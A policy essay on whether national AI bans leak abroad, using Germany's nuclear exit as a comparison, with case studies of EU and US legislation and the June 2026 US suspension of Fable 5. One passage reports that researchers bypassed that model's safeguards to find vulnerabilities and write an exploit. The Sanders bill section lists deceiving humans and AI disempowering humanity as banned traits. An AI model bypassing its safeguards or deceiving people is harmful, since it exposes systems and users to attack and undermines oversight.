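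Article 5 prohibits using certain AI systems in the Union but not developing them. A company in Munich could build a social scoring system and sell it only outside the Union without breaking this rule, and Amnesty International criticised EU lawmakers in 2024 for leaving such exports legal. Germany's nuclear law is close to the reverse, since it lets Germans use nuclear power but not generate it.

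Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places a system on the Union market, wherever the provider is based, and any organisation in the Union that uses AI professionally. It also covers providers and users in other countries if the system's output is used in the Union.

An employer in Lyon might send recordings of staff meetings to a contractor outside the Union, whose software infers each speaker's mood, and get back a report. The Act applies to the contractor because the employer uses the output in the Union, even though the AI system runs elsewhere. The preamble gives a similar example of outsourced work and states the aim as "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". Lawmakers had anticipated the kind of evasion that Lancieri and colleagues describe and tried to prevent it.

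Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to a company with European customers or assets. A small contractor with neither may ignore it, so regulators would probably pursue the employer in Lyon.

The prohibitions apply to particular purposes and techniques, however powerful the system is. The Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But those rules only require providers to do things such as test the models and report serious incidents. The Act therefore shows how lawmakers can extend a ban to foreign services, though it does not ban powerful AI.

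### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban a class of AI defined by what it can do. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

The first of the bill's three main parts permanently bans artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the class more broadly, including systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone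 could easily modify to do so.

The second part bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The third part pauses work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new federal department is fully staffed and has issued rules.

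The precursor ban could have large effects immediately. The sponsors say that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which criticizes the bill, argues that by that description it would outlaw the systems leading laboratories are developing now. If so, American customers would lose services they already use, and any foreign company with a comparable model would have an obvious market.

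Whether those customers could switch to a foreign provider is less clear. According to Reason, no person may "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with a precursor trait, and deploying includes internal as well as external use. These four verbs affect foreign AI in different ways:

- *Possess* would cover an American company that downloads a foreign open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can copy and run. The company would hold a copy on its own computers even though it had built nothing.
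- *Deploy* might cover an American company that connects a foreign model to its internal systems. It would more naturally cover the foreign provider, which puts the model into operation and offers it to customers.
- *Fund* might include subscription fees, since they help to pay for the model. But people who buy a product don't usually say that they are funding its manufacturer, and a court might want clearer wording before sending a customer to prison.
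- *Develop* would not cover a customer who only sends questions to a finished model.

The bill therefore goes well beyond a production ban. It would stop Americans from running a banned foreign model in the United States, but its wording doesn't plainly forbid paying for answers from one hosted abroad. Congress could forbid that too by adding the words "use" and "purchase access to". Many companies would probably stay away from such services even under the present wording, because the penalties extend to reckless violations and in some cases reach 20 years in prison.

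The rules for advanced AI after the pause cover foreign sellers more clearly. According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter. A foreign provider with American subscribers is selling AI, so it would need one too. Cappelletti adds that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. During the pause, however, a rule against development alone would leave foreign laboratories free to keep improving their models.

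That possibility underlies one of the main objections to the bill. According to Roll Call, Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward agreements banning superintelligence, but the domestic ban wouldn't depend on them.

### A moratorium on data centres

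In March, Sanders had already introduced a bill that deals with movement abroad differently. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, federal review of AI products before release, policies to share the economic gains with workers, and a local say over new sites. Existing data centres could keep running as they are.

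A company that couldn't build in Virginia might build in Canada instead. Section 4 of the bill tries to prevent this by prohibiting equipment exports to any country without laws comparable to those the bill calls for at home. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale.

The export ban would start on the day of enactment, so the United States might be requiring other countries to have laws that it hadn't yet passed itself. Few if any countries now have all of these laws, which include rules on union jobs in data centres as well as on AI safety, so the clause might at first ban exports of American AI hardware to almost every country.

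The American bill would cut off supplies to foreign data centres, whereas Germany let its fuel and enrichment plants go on supplying foreign reactors. Cutting off supplies could make leakage slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't remove hardware already installed abroad or stop other countries from making their own chips.

The bill also doesn't prohibit buying AI services from abroad, so an American company could rent computing in an existing foreign data centre or subscribe to a foreign model without breaking the moratorium. The moratorium limits production but does not ban customers from using AI.

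The bill's findings show how much leakage worries the industry. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying he favours trying to slow down if other countries do too.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a broader answer, in which states would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and check whether each country enforced them. The organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual models, if their governments ran competent systems of licensing and oversight.

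Member states could then ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries and refuse to export specialised chips to them. The organisation might require both measures for certification, so a country that wanted to keep its access to members' markets would have to impose the same restrictions on uncertified countries. Those countries would lose more trade with each new member.

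Aviation has a working system of this type, and Trager and colleagues drew on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The penalty applied to every Mexican airline, including the careful ones, so they all had a reason to press their government for better oversight.

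An AI import ban would be much harder to enforce. An inspector can see which country an aircraft comes from, but a chair designed with the help of a banned model looks like any other chair. Forced labour also leaves no trace in a finished shirt, so a 2021 American law presumes that all goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A similar presumption about AI could block nearly everything from an uncertified country, because companies now use AI for so many kinds of work. Few governments would impose that on China or the United States, so the import ban would be most credible after the largest economies had joined.

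Some later proposals focus on computing hardware, which is easier to find in a supply chain than AI is. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and cap the computing used for training. Section 4 of the data centre bill also resembles the export half of the certification plan, except that a single country would judge whether other countries' laws were good enough.

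Lancieri and colleagues doubt that countries will agree on common rules for AI. They expect fragmentation with "occasional bursts of cooperation", because governments see too much at stake to let others set the terms. They think clubs of countries with similar interests are more likely, and a certification system could start as one. But the club would do little to reduce leakage if the countries where the best foreign providers are based stayed out.

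Trade law is a smaller obstacle to a ban than it may seem. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) notes that trade agreements forbid discrimination against foreign companies but allow exceptions for aims such as public health, privacy and national security. Two disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) suggest how judges might apply such exceptions.

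In the first case, the United States barred shrimp imports from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found the scheme arbitrary, partly because the United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed different programmes if they were comparably effective. An import ban based on certifying countries can therefore be lawful if the test is flexible and fairly applied.

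The second dispute was about online gambling. Antigua complained that the United States wouldn't let Antiguan companies take bets over the internet from Americans. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but objected that the United States hadn't shown that the ban applied equally to American companies offering remote bets on horse races. A state would be in a better position to refuse a class of AI service from abroad if it also forbade its own companies to provide it.

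### What a bank could still buy

The table shows what a bank could do if its state banned all AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It compares a production ban, which covers both training and running such systems, with a use ban.

| What the bank wants | Production ban | Use ban |
|---|---|---|
| A covered open-weight model on its own servers at home | Illegal | Illegal |
| A chat assistant that a foreign provider runs abroad | Legal | Illegal |
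| Loan software from a local vendor that sends documents to a covered model abroad | Legal | Illegal |
| Market reports that a foreign firm writes with a covered model | Legal | Depends on whether the law covers outputs |
| Payment software that foreign engineers wrote with a covered model but that contains no AI | Legal | Legal, unless the law covers goods made with AI |
| A fraud detector too small to fall within the ban | Legal | Legal |

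Under the production ban, the bank loses only the first item, and it could keep even that if the law covered training a model but not running one. Its staff might notice no difference, since a foreign provider could offer the same assistant through the same website.

The loan software is the difficult case. A loan officer clicks a button marked "summarise application", and the software sends the customer's documents to a model in another country. The bank bought a program for processing loans and may not know which model the software uses. The vendor can also switch models without changing anything on the screen.

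Under the production ban, whether this is legal depends on where the computer is. If the vendor moved the same model to a data centre inside the country, whoever ran it there would break the law, though the bank would receive the same summaries. Under the use ban, the bank is breaking the law wherever the model runs, whether or not it knows.

Lawmakers would have to decide how much the bank should have to find out. They could punish only knowing use, but that would reward banks for not asking. They could make the bank liable in every case, but that would be harsh when a vendor lies. Or they could require vendors to disclose every model their products rely on, and hold the bank responsible only if it fails to check. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has already required banks to keep a register of their contracts for computing services, including important subcontractors,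 which supervisors can ask to see. A regulator enforcing a use ban could require the register to list AI models too.

The bank receives only the market reports and never uses the foreign firm's model itself. A ban on using the system would probably not cover reading the reports, but a clause on outputs like the one in Article 2 of the EU AI Act could. The payment software is harder to cover because no AI system is involved once the engineers have finished the code. Only a rule of the kind Trager and colleagues proposed would apply to it.

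A vendor could also replace the large foreign model with a small one trained on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model might summarise loan applications almost as well, even if its own training took far fewer than 10^25 operations. If the law counted only those operations, the bank could legally use the small model despite the ban on use.

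## How importing AI services differs from importing electricity

A bank that subscribes to a foreign model and a factory that runs on power from the French nuclear plant at Cattenom both depend on equipment that another state regulates. But power lines limit how much electricity can cross a border, and AI services face no comparable limit. Most of the extra foreign electricity that made up for Germany's closed reactors came from coal and gas plants, whereas a foreign AI provider would usually serve its new customers with the kind of system their own state had banned. The supplier's government can also cut off AI services much faster than electricity, as the United States did to users of two leading models in June 2026.

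### How much can cross the border

Germany can import only as much electricity as its cross-border lines can carry, and new lines are slow and expensive to build. NordLink, a 1.4-gigawatt cable between Norway and Germany, cost between €1.5 billion and €2 billion and took almost six years to go from the investment decision to the first trial operation. Once the lines are full, German plants have to supply the rest, which limits the leakage rate.

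AI services travel over cables too, but text takes up very little of their capacity. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, handled about 32 trillion tokens of prompts in the last full week of June 2026, according to *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026). A token is a fragment of a word, roughly four characters long, so this is about 128 terabytes, or 1.7 gigabits per second. One modern transatlantic cable can carry more than 100,000 times as much. Images and video need more capacity. Distance also adds a delay, which *Europe's AI Strategy* (Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx, 2026) gives as one reason to build more data centres in Europe for running models. But neither capacity nor delay limits imports the way a full power line does.

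A state could try to limit imports of AI services by blocking network access. Italy did something close to this by accident in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked Italian users of ChatGPT for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that disguise a user's location. A block would probably work better against banks and hospitals, which regulators inspect, than against individuals.

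Computing capacity abroad limits imports of AI services more than the network does. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If Denmark banned a class of AI, American providers could probably serve Danish customers from the data centres they already have. If the United States banned it, much of the world's capacity would fall under the ban. American customers would have to compete with everyone else for the remaining capacity until foreign companies built more, which would take years.

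### Where the extra supply comes from

Neighbouring reactors usually have no spare output to meet extra German demand. An AI model's parameters, by contrast, can be copied onto as many computers as its owner has, and every copy works as well as the original. If a new customer subscribes to a banned model, another copy of that model meets the extra demand.

Suppose companies in a country send 100 million requests a day to AI models hosted there, and the state then bans those models. The companies redirect 70 million requests to equivalent models abroad and 20 million to smaller, legal models at home, and they drop the other 10 million. The leakage rate, meaning the share of the banned activity that moves abroad, is 70 percent. When Germany phased out nuclear power, by contrast, almost none of its nuclear generation moved abroad.

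There are two exceptions. If a foreign provider's chips are all busy, a new customer displaces an old one, and total use stays the same until the provider adds capacity. The second exception is training. A foreign developer doesn't retrain an existing model for each new customer, so in this respect the model is like a French reactor that would have run anyway.

Over several years, however, foreign customers help pay for the next model. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues estimated what American AI companies would have to charge to earn the returns their investors expect. The companies would need about $800 a month from each of the 220 million office workers in the United States and allied industrial countries, or $2,400 if they could sell only to the 70 million in the United States. The estimate rests on many assumptions, including that only office workers or their employers pay. But it suggests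 that customers outside the United States would have to supply about two-thirds of the revenue, so their demand could affect how many models the companies train. German purchases matter much less to French decisions about building reactors, because Germany's nuclear imports equal the output of only one or two reactors.

### Differences in quality

A kilowatt-hour from France works like one from a closed German reactor, provided it arrives at the same time of day. AI models differ in quality, so what customers lose under a ban depends partly on which foreign models they can still use. If Germany banned the most capable models at home, its companies could keep using the leading American models with no loss of quality. If the United States banned those models or stopped selling them abroad, the best alternatives would probably be Chinese open-weight models.

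Those models trail the American leaders by roughly four to seven months. The top open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In September the gap was about seven months on a spatial reasoning test based on furniture assembly. On a broader capability index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also found that Chinese models of every kind have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

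The gap can look smaller just after a Chinese release. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies tend to publish tests that suit their models, but an independent index ranked Kimi K3 third, behind only those two models.

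People disagree about how much a delay of several months matters. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues think most businesses have little need for the most capable models, which matter mainly for cybersecurity and research. They also note that in June 2026 a million tokens cost 24 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.60 with Claude Opus 4.8. Grimm argues in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that in law, trading and competition between companies, slightly better performance can bring a much larger reward. Both can be right about different customers. A model that is several months old could be good enough for sorting invoices but not for defending a network against attackers who have the latest one.

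Prices are harder to compare for AI services than for electricity, because a token isn't a standard unit of work. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A customer who switches to GLM-5.2 for its cheaper tokens will therefore save less than the difference in token prices would suggest.

A ban in the leading country might also slow the countries behind it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as almost certain that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, caught up partly by distilling American models. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, foreign laboratories would lose that source of training material. They would also face less competition, so it is unclear whether they would be worse off.

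### How much Europe already imports

Germany's net electricity imports in 2024 were about 5 percent of its consumption. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for how much of the AI used in Europe comes from abroad, but surveys suggest the great majority does.

*KI aus China?* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports a telephone survey of 603 German companies with at least 20 employees, conducted between early July and mid-August that year. Among those that use AI, 76 percent use ChatGPT, 35 percent Microsoft Copilot and 28 percent Google's Gemini. All three percentages were higher than in 2025. Only 6 percent use AI from the German software company SAP, and none reported using Mistral, the leading European developer. These figures count companies rather than requests, and one company could name several products, so they don't give market shares. European models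 still seem unlikely to account for more than a small part of total use.

Private use looks similar. In June, Bitkom (2026) found that 71 percent of German AI users used ChatGPT and 50 percent used Gemini. But 67 percent of respondents said they would like to use German AI, and 72 percent thought Germany depended too much on the United States for AI.

Other surveys covered technology more broadly. European Cloud (2026) reports that the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, surveyed 5,600 companies in July. It found that 88 percent used American cloud services, software or AI, though only 31 percent described themselves as strongly dependent. ZEW's *Digital Sovereignty* found, in a survey of about 1,100 German companies in September 2025, that reported dependence was especially strong for software and generative AI and had grown since 2024. Non-EU countries supply more than 80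 percent of the European Union's digital technology, according to EU figures that Nolan cites.

However, using an American company's model isn't always an import in the sense that matters for a production ban. When a company in Hamburg uses ChatGPT, the answers may come from a data centre in Virginia or one in Frankfurt. If they come from Frankfurt, a German ban on running such models would stop the computing there. A German company that runs Meta's open-weight Llama on its own servers also produces the service in Germany, and some of the 8 percent of AI-using companies that named Llama may do this. Power from a plant in Germany is German electricity whoever owns the plant, but with AI the computer and the company that controls the model are often in different countries.

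The high share of foreign AI also changes what a ban could achieve. Germany's nuclear ban ended a large domestic industry, but the country develops few leading AI models, so a ban on training the most capable ones would affect almost nobody at present. A ban on running them would mostly move American companies' computing from German data centres to other countries.

### Reversing a ban

Germany's reactors become harder to restart each year as dismantling continues. The operator of the Gundremmingen plant in Bavaria blew up its two cooling towers in October 2025. Even where a restart is still technically possible, it would require new equipment, trained staff and fuel.

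A stored AI model can fit on a single hard drive. The parameters of Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An owner that kept its computers and staff could put the model back into service quickly. The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, after 18 days, and customers had access again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

That was a short interruption, and a ban lasting years would be harder to reverse because chips would wear out or go to other uses and researchers would find work elsewhere. The French AI and Digital Council already sees the American restrictions as a chance for European companies to recruit foreign researchers working in the United States, and a ban would give researchers a much stronger reason to leave.

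The stored model would also lose most of its commercial value. A reactor that closed in 2023 could compete in 2026 because electricity hasn't changed, but a model from 2023 would be far behind anything now on sale. The state's companies would have to train new models, and catching up is difficult even with a lot of money. Grimm points out that Meta will spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence, and has offered some researchers over $100 million, yet still trails the leaders.

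An AI ban is therefore easy to undo in the first months and much harder after that, at least for a country that wants to compete with the leaders. Models are also easy to store, which is a problem for a government that wants the ban to last. Inspectors can see whether a cooling tower is still standing, but they can't easily prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. If the model was open-weight, people in other countries would still have copies.

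### When French reactors failed

Importers also depend on their suppliers' ability and willingness to sell. Electricity importers faced this risk in 2022, when more French reactors shut down than anyone had planned for. In late 2021 the state-owned operator EDF had found cracks in important cooling pipes, and took more reactors offline for inspection and repair. Others were already closed for maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. At the end of August 2022, 32 of the country's 56 reactors were out of service, and the price of French power for delivery the following year rose above €1,000 per megawatt-hour. French reactors produced 279 TWh in 2022, the least since 1988.

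France became a net importer of electricity that year for the first time since 1980. Germany, which usually received French nuclear power, sold France more electricity than it bought, sending power from coal, gas and wind over the same grid. In September President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Olaf Scholz agreed that France would send gas to Germany, which had lost most of its Russian supply, and that Germany would help France with electricity.

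The outages also affected Germany's nuclear exit, even though Germany was exporting electricity at the time. In late September economy minister Robert Habeck said that two of the country's last three reactors would probably have to run into 2023, and gave the poor outlook for French reactors as a main reason.

This kind of mutual help requires both countries to have power plants that can supply each other. If a foreign provider fails, a state that has banned a class of AI has no equivalent models of its own to run instead or to offer other countries.

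### Complaints from Sweden and Norway

Sweden and Norway sell electricity to Germany, and both have complained that German demand raises their prices. On 12 December 2024, the windless day when German prices peaked, the price of power in southern Norway rose to its highest level since 2009. Norway's energy minister, Terje Aasland, used an obscenity to describe the situation to the *Financial Times*. Sweden's energy minister, Ebba Busch, blamed Germany's decision to close its reactors.

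The complaint has a sound basis, because market coupling raises power prices in southern Sweden when Germany is short of power. Swedish consumers lose from this, although Swedish power companies gain. But Germany's nuclear exit was only one cause of the shortage in December 2024. Sweden had also closed six of its own 12 reactors since 1999, all in the southern half of the country, where prices are now highest.

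Neither government could stop selling to Germany that evening. Both countries belong to the joint auction, in which sellers can't turn away German buyers, and European law restricts export bans as well as import bans. They can, however, refuse to build or renew cables. In June 2024 Sweden rejected the Hansa PowerBridge, a planned 700-megawatt link to Germany, partly because it would have raised prices in southern Sweden. Norway's governing Labour Party said in December 2024 that it didn't want to renew two old cables to Denmark at the end of their service lives. Decisions like these reduce trade over years, which gives an importer time to build its own plants.

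### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An AI supplier can act much faster. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

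Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that the order could also apply to software that sends requests to the models automatically, such as a loan program that a bank buys from a local vendor.

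The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that recalling models over such narrow flaws would halt nearly all new releases if it became the general standard. It also trained an additional filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but caused harmless programming requests to be refused more often.

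The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, a date that Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also records. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 returned less equally. A group of American organisations received government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners at the end of the month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

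European politicians reacted with alarm. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, objecting that the measure treated a "trusted partner" like everyone else. European Cloud reports that the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. It also quotes the security company ESET as saying that critical systems across Europe had "just… stopped". ESET's claim is hard to believe, because the model had been on general sale for only three days and the research firm Forrester judged that few companies had yet built it deeply into their systems.

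The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in France the following week. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron tried to secure European access through an arrangement for "trusted partners". The partners could be countries or companies, according to The National (2026), which also quoted Merz's hope for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington. Germany and France were asking another government for access to a service, whereas German electricity buyers do not need permission from Paris because the auction accepts their bids automatically.

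The Commission had already proposed measures on 3 June to reduce dependence on foreign technology. One would triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. But more data centres would not by themselves have prevented the shutdown. As the French AI and Digital Council points out, an American company can switch off its service even if it runs on computers in France. Europe would also need models that no foreign government could withdraw, such as European models or open-weight models it had already downloaded.

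### What users switched to

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* used OpenRouter's daily traffic figures to calculate each developer's percentage of prompt tokens. The suspension began late in the second week shown here.

| Week | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 0 | 28.9 | 37.9 |
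| 9–15 June | 20.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 0 | 24.5 | 43.1 |
| 16–22 June | 17.7 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 25.3 | 37.2 |
| 23–29 June | 17.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 22.1 | 37.0 |

The article concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. The timing makes this plausible, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and Z.ai would probably have gained users even without the suspension. The article also exaggerates Z.ai's rise, because its daily figures imply that Z.ai had a share of nearly 2 percent in early June rather than zero.

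The five Chinese developers' combined share stayed at about two-thirds every week, so much of Z.ai's gain may have come from other Chinese companies. Chinese models had also become popular on OpenRouter long before the suspension. Forkast, which counts enterprise traffic, puts their share at 30 percent or more in every week since early February 2026, compared with 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025.

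Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell only slightly, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable 5 launched to 5.63 trillion in the last full week of June, which was still more than before the launch. Many customers probably went back to Anthropic's older models. The company's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the suspension, but later recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

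OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can change models by editing a line of code, so they switch more readily than most companies. Bitkom's survey of German companies began a week after the suspension ended and found hardly any move to Chinese or European models. Among companies using AI, only 2 percent used DeepSeek and 1 percent used Alibaba's Qwen. Only 3 percent used Claude, so few had needed to switch. The American products that German companies used most gained customers over the year, despite what politicians said about independence.

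### Would a supplier cut off Europe for longer?

A general and lasting American cut-off seems unlikely, because it would hurt American companies too. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues argue that those companies can't earn enough without European customers. They think Washington can only delay Europe's access to the most capable models until open-weight models catch up, which currently takes months. Grimm adds that the US government may have singled out foreigners only because export controls were the easiest legal way to take Fable 5 away from everyone. He thinks later restrictions will be more precise.

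The commercial argument is reassuring about ordinary disputes, but it holds only if companies' interests decide the outcome. In June 2026 Anthropic objected publicly to the order but complied the same day. Governments also restrict services for reasons unrelated to trade. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council.

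A state that bans a class of AI at home gives up some protection against such decisions. Europe has few leading models now, but it could try to develop more, and its companies can keep copies of open-weight models to run in an emergency. A production ban that covered running models would forbid both. When Germany closed its reactors, it kept coal and gas plants that can replace imported power, though at a higher price and with more pollution.

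### Closing a route through third countries

A supplier state can also block trade that passes through other countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent time on them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre, so that only the results of the computing crossed the border. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, issued a rule to prevent companies from circumventing the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026).

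The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports covered chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

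The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across connected buildings. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned companies are exempt.

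No comparable rule governs the electricity trade. An equivalent would be France forbidding Belgium to resell French power to German companies, and enforcing the ban by refusing to supply parts for Belgian power plants. The United States can attempt such a rule for AI because foreign data centre operators want its chips and will need more of them. That gives Washington influence over data centres it doesn't own, in countries whose laws may allow the trade.

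The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so its effect on Chinese companies is still unknown. They could split their work among unconnected data centres or use Chinese chips, and sellers can claim they didn't know who the final customer was. The rule also covers computing hardware, not finished models. It removed an American control category for model parameters, which was created in January 2025 and which the government had already stopped enforcing. A Chinese laboratory may therefore find it harder to rent chips for training a new model, but people around the world can still download the latest one it has released.

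## Which reasons for an AI ban survive leakage

If a country bans a class of AI but its people keep buying the same services from abroad, the ban may still achieve most of its purpose or almost none of it, depending on the reason for the ban. Germany's nuclear exit kept most of its value as a safety measure because a reactor endangers people nearby much more than people far away. Few of the harms people fear from AI weaken with distance, so each reason for a ban needs to be assessed separately.

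### Who has compared Germany's exit with AI policy

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history, but mainly on the history of weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Many discuss arms races, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz defends such comparisons even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

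Both sides of the debate about restraining AI cite Germany's exit from nuclear power. In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, treats it as a warning. Bratton argues that Germans rejected a useful technology out of fear and suffered coal smoke and dependence on Russian oil and gas as a result. Bratton thinks Europe is repeating the mistake, and that it now has "AI regulation but not much AI to regulate" and relies more than ever on American and Chinese platforms.

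Bratton exaggerates the German half of this argument. He puts German deaths from coal at about 5,500 a year, compares them with an estimated 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl, and concludes that the exit inflicts 1.25 Chernobyls a year. That blames the exit for nearly all of Germany's coal deaths, although the country burned far more coal than France long before 2011. Jarvis and colleagues attributed at most about 1,100 deaths a year to the closures. Bratton's claim about Russian energy is even weaker. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that gas plants generated an extra 8.3 TWh a year because of the closures, which would take only about 2 percent of the gas Germany was using at the time.

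Charlie Harrison finds encouragement in the same events in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. Harrison, who has taken part in protests against AI, looked for cases in which public pressure had restrained a profitable technology. Germany qualified because Merkel's government withdrew the reactor lifetime extensions of 2010, even though they were expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, but this is a guess based on a few hours' research per case. A companion study, *Go Mobilize*, treats the European campaign against genetically modified crops as a better parallel because it succeeded without a disaster like Fukushima.

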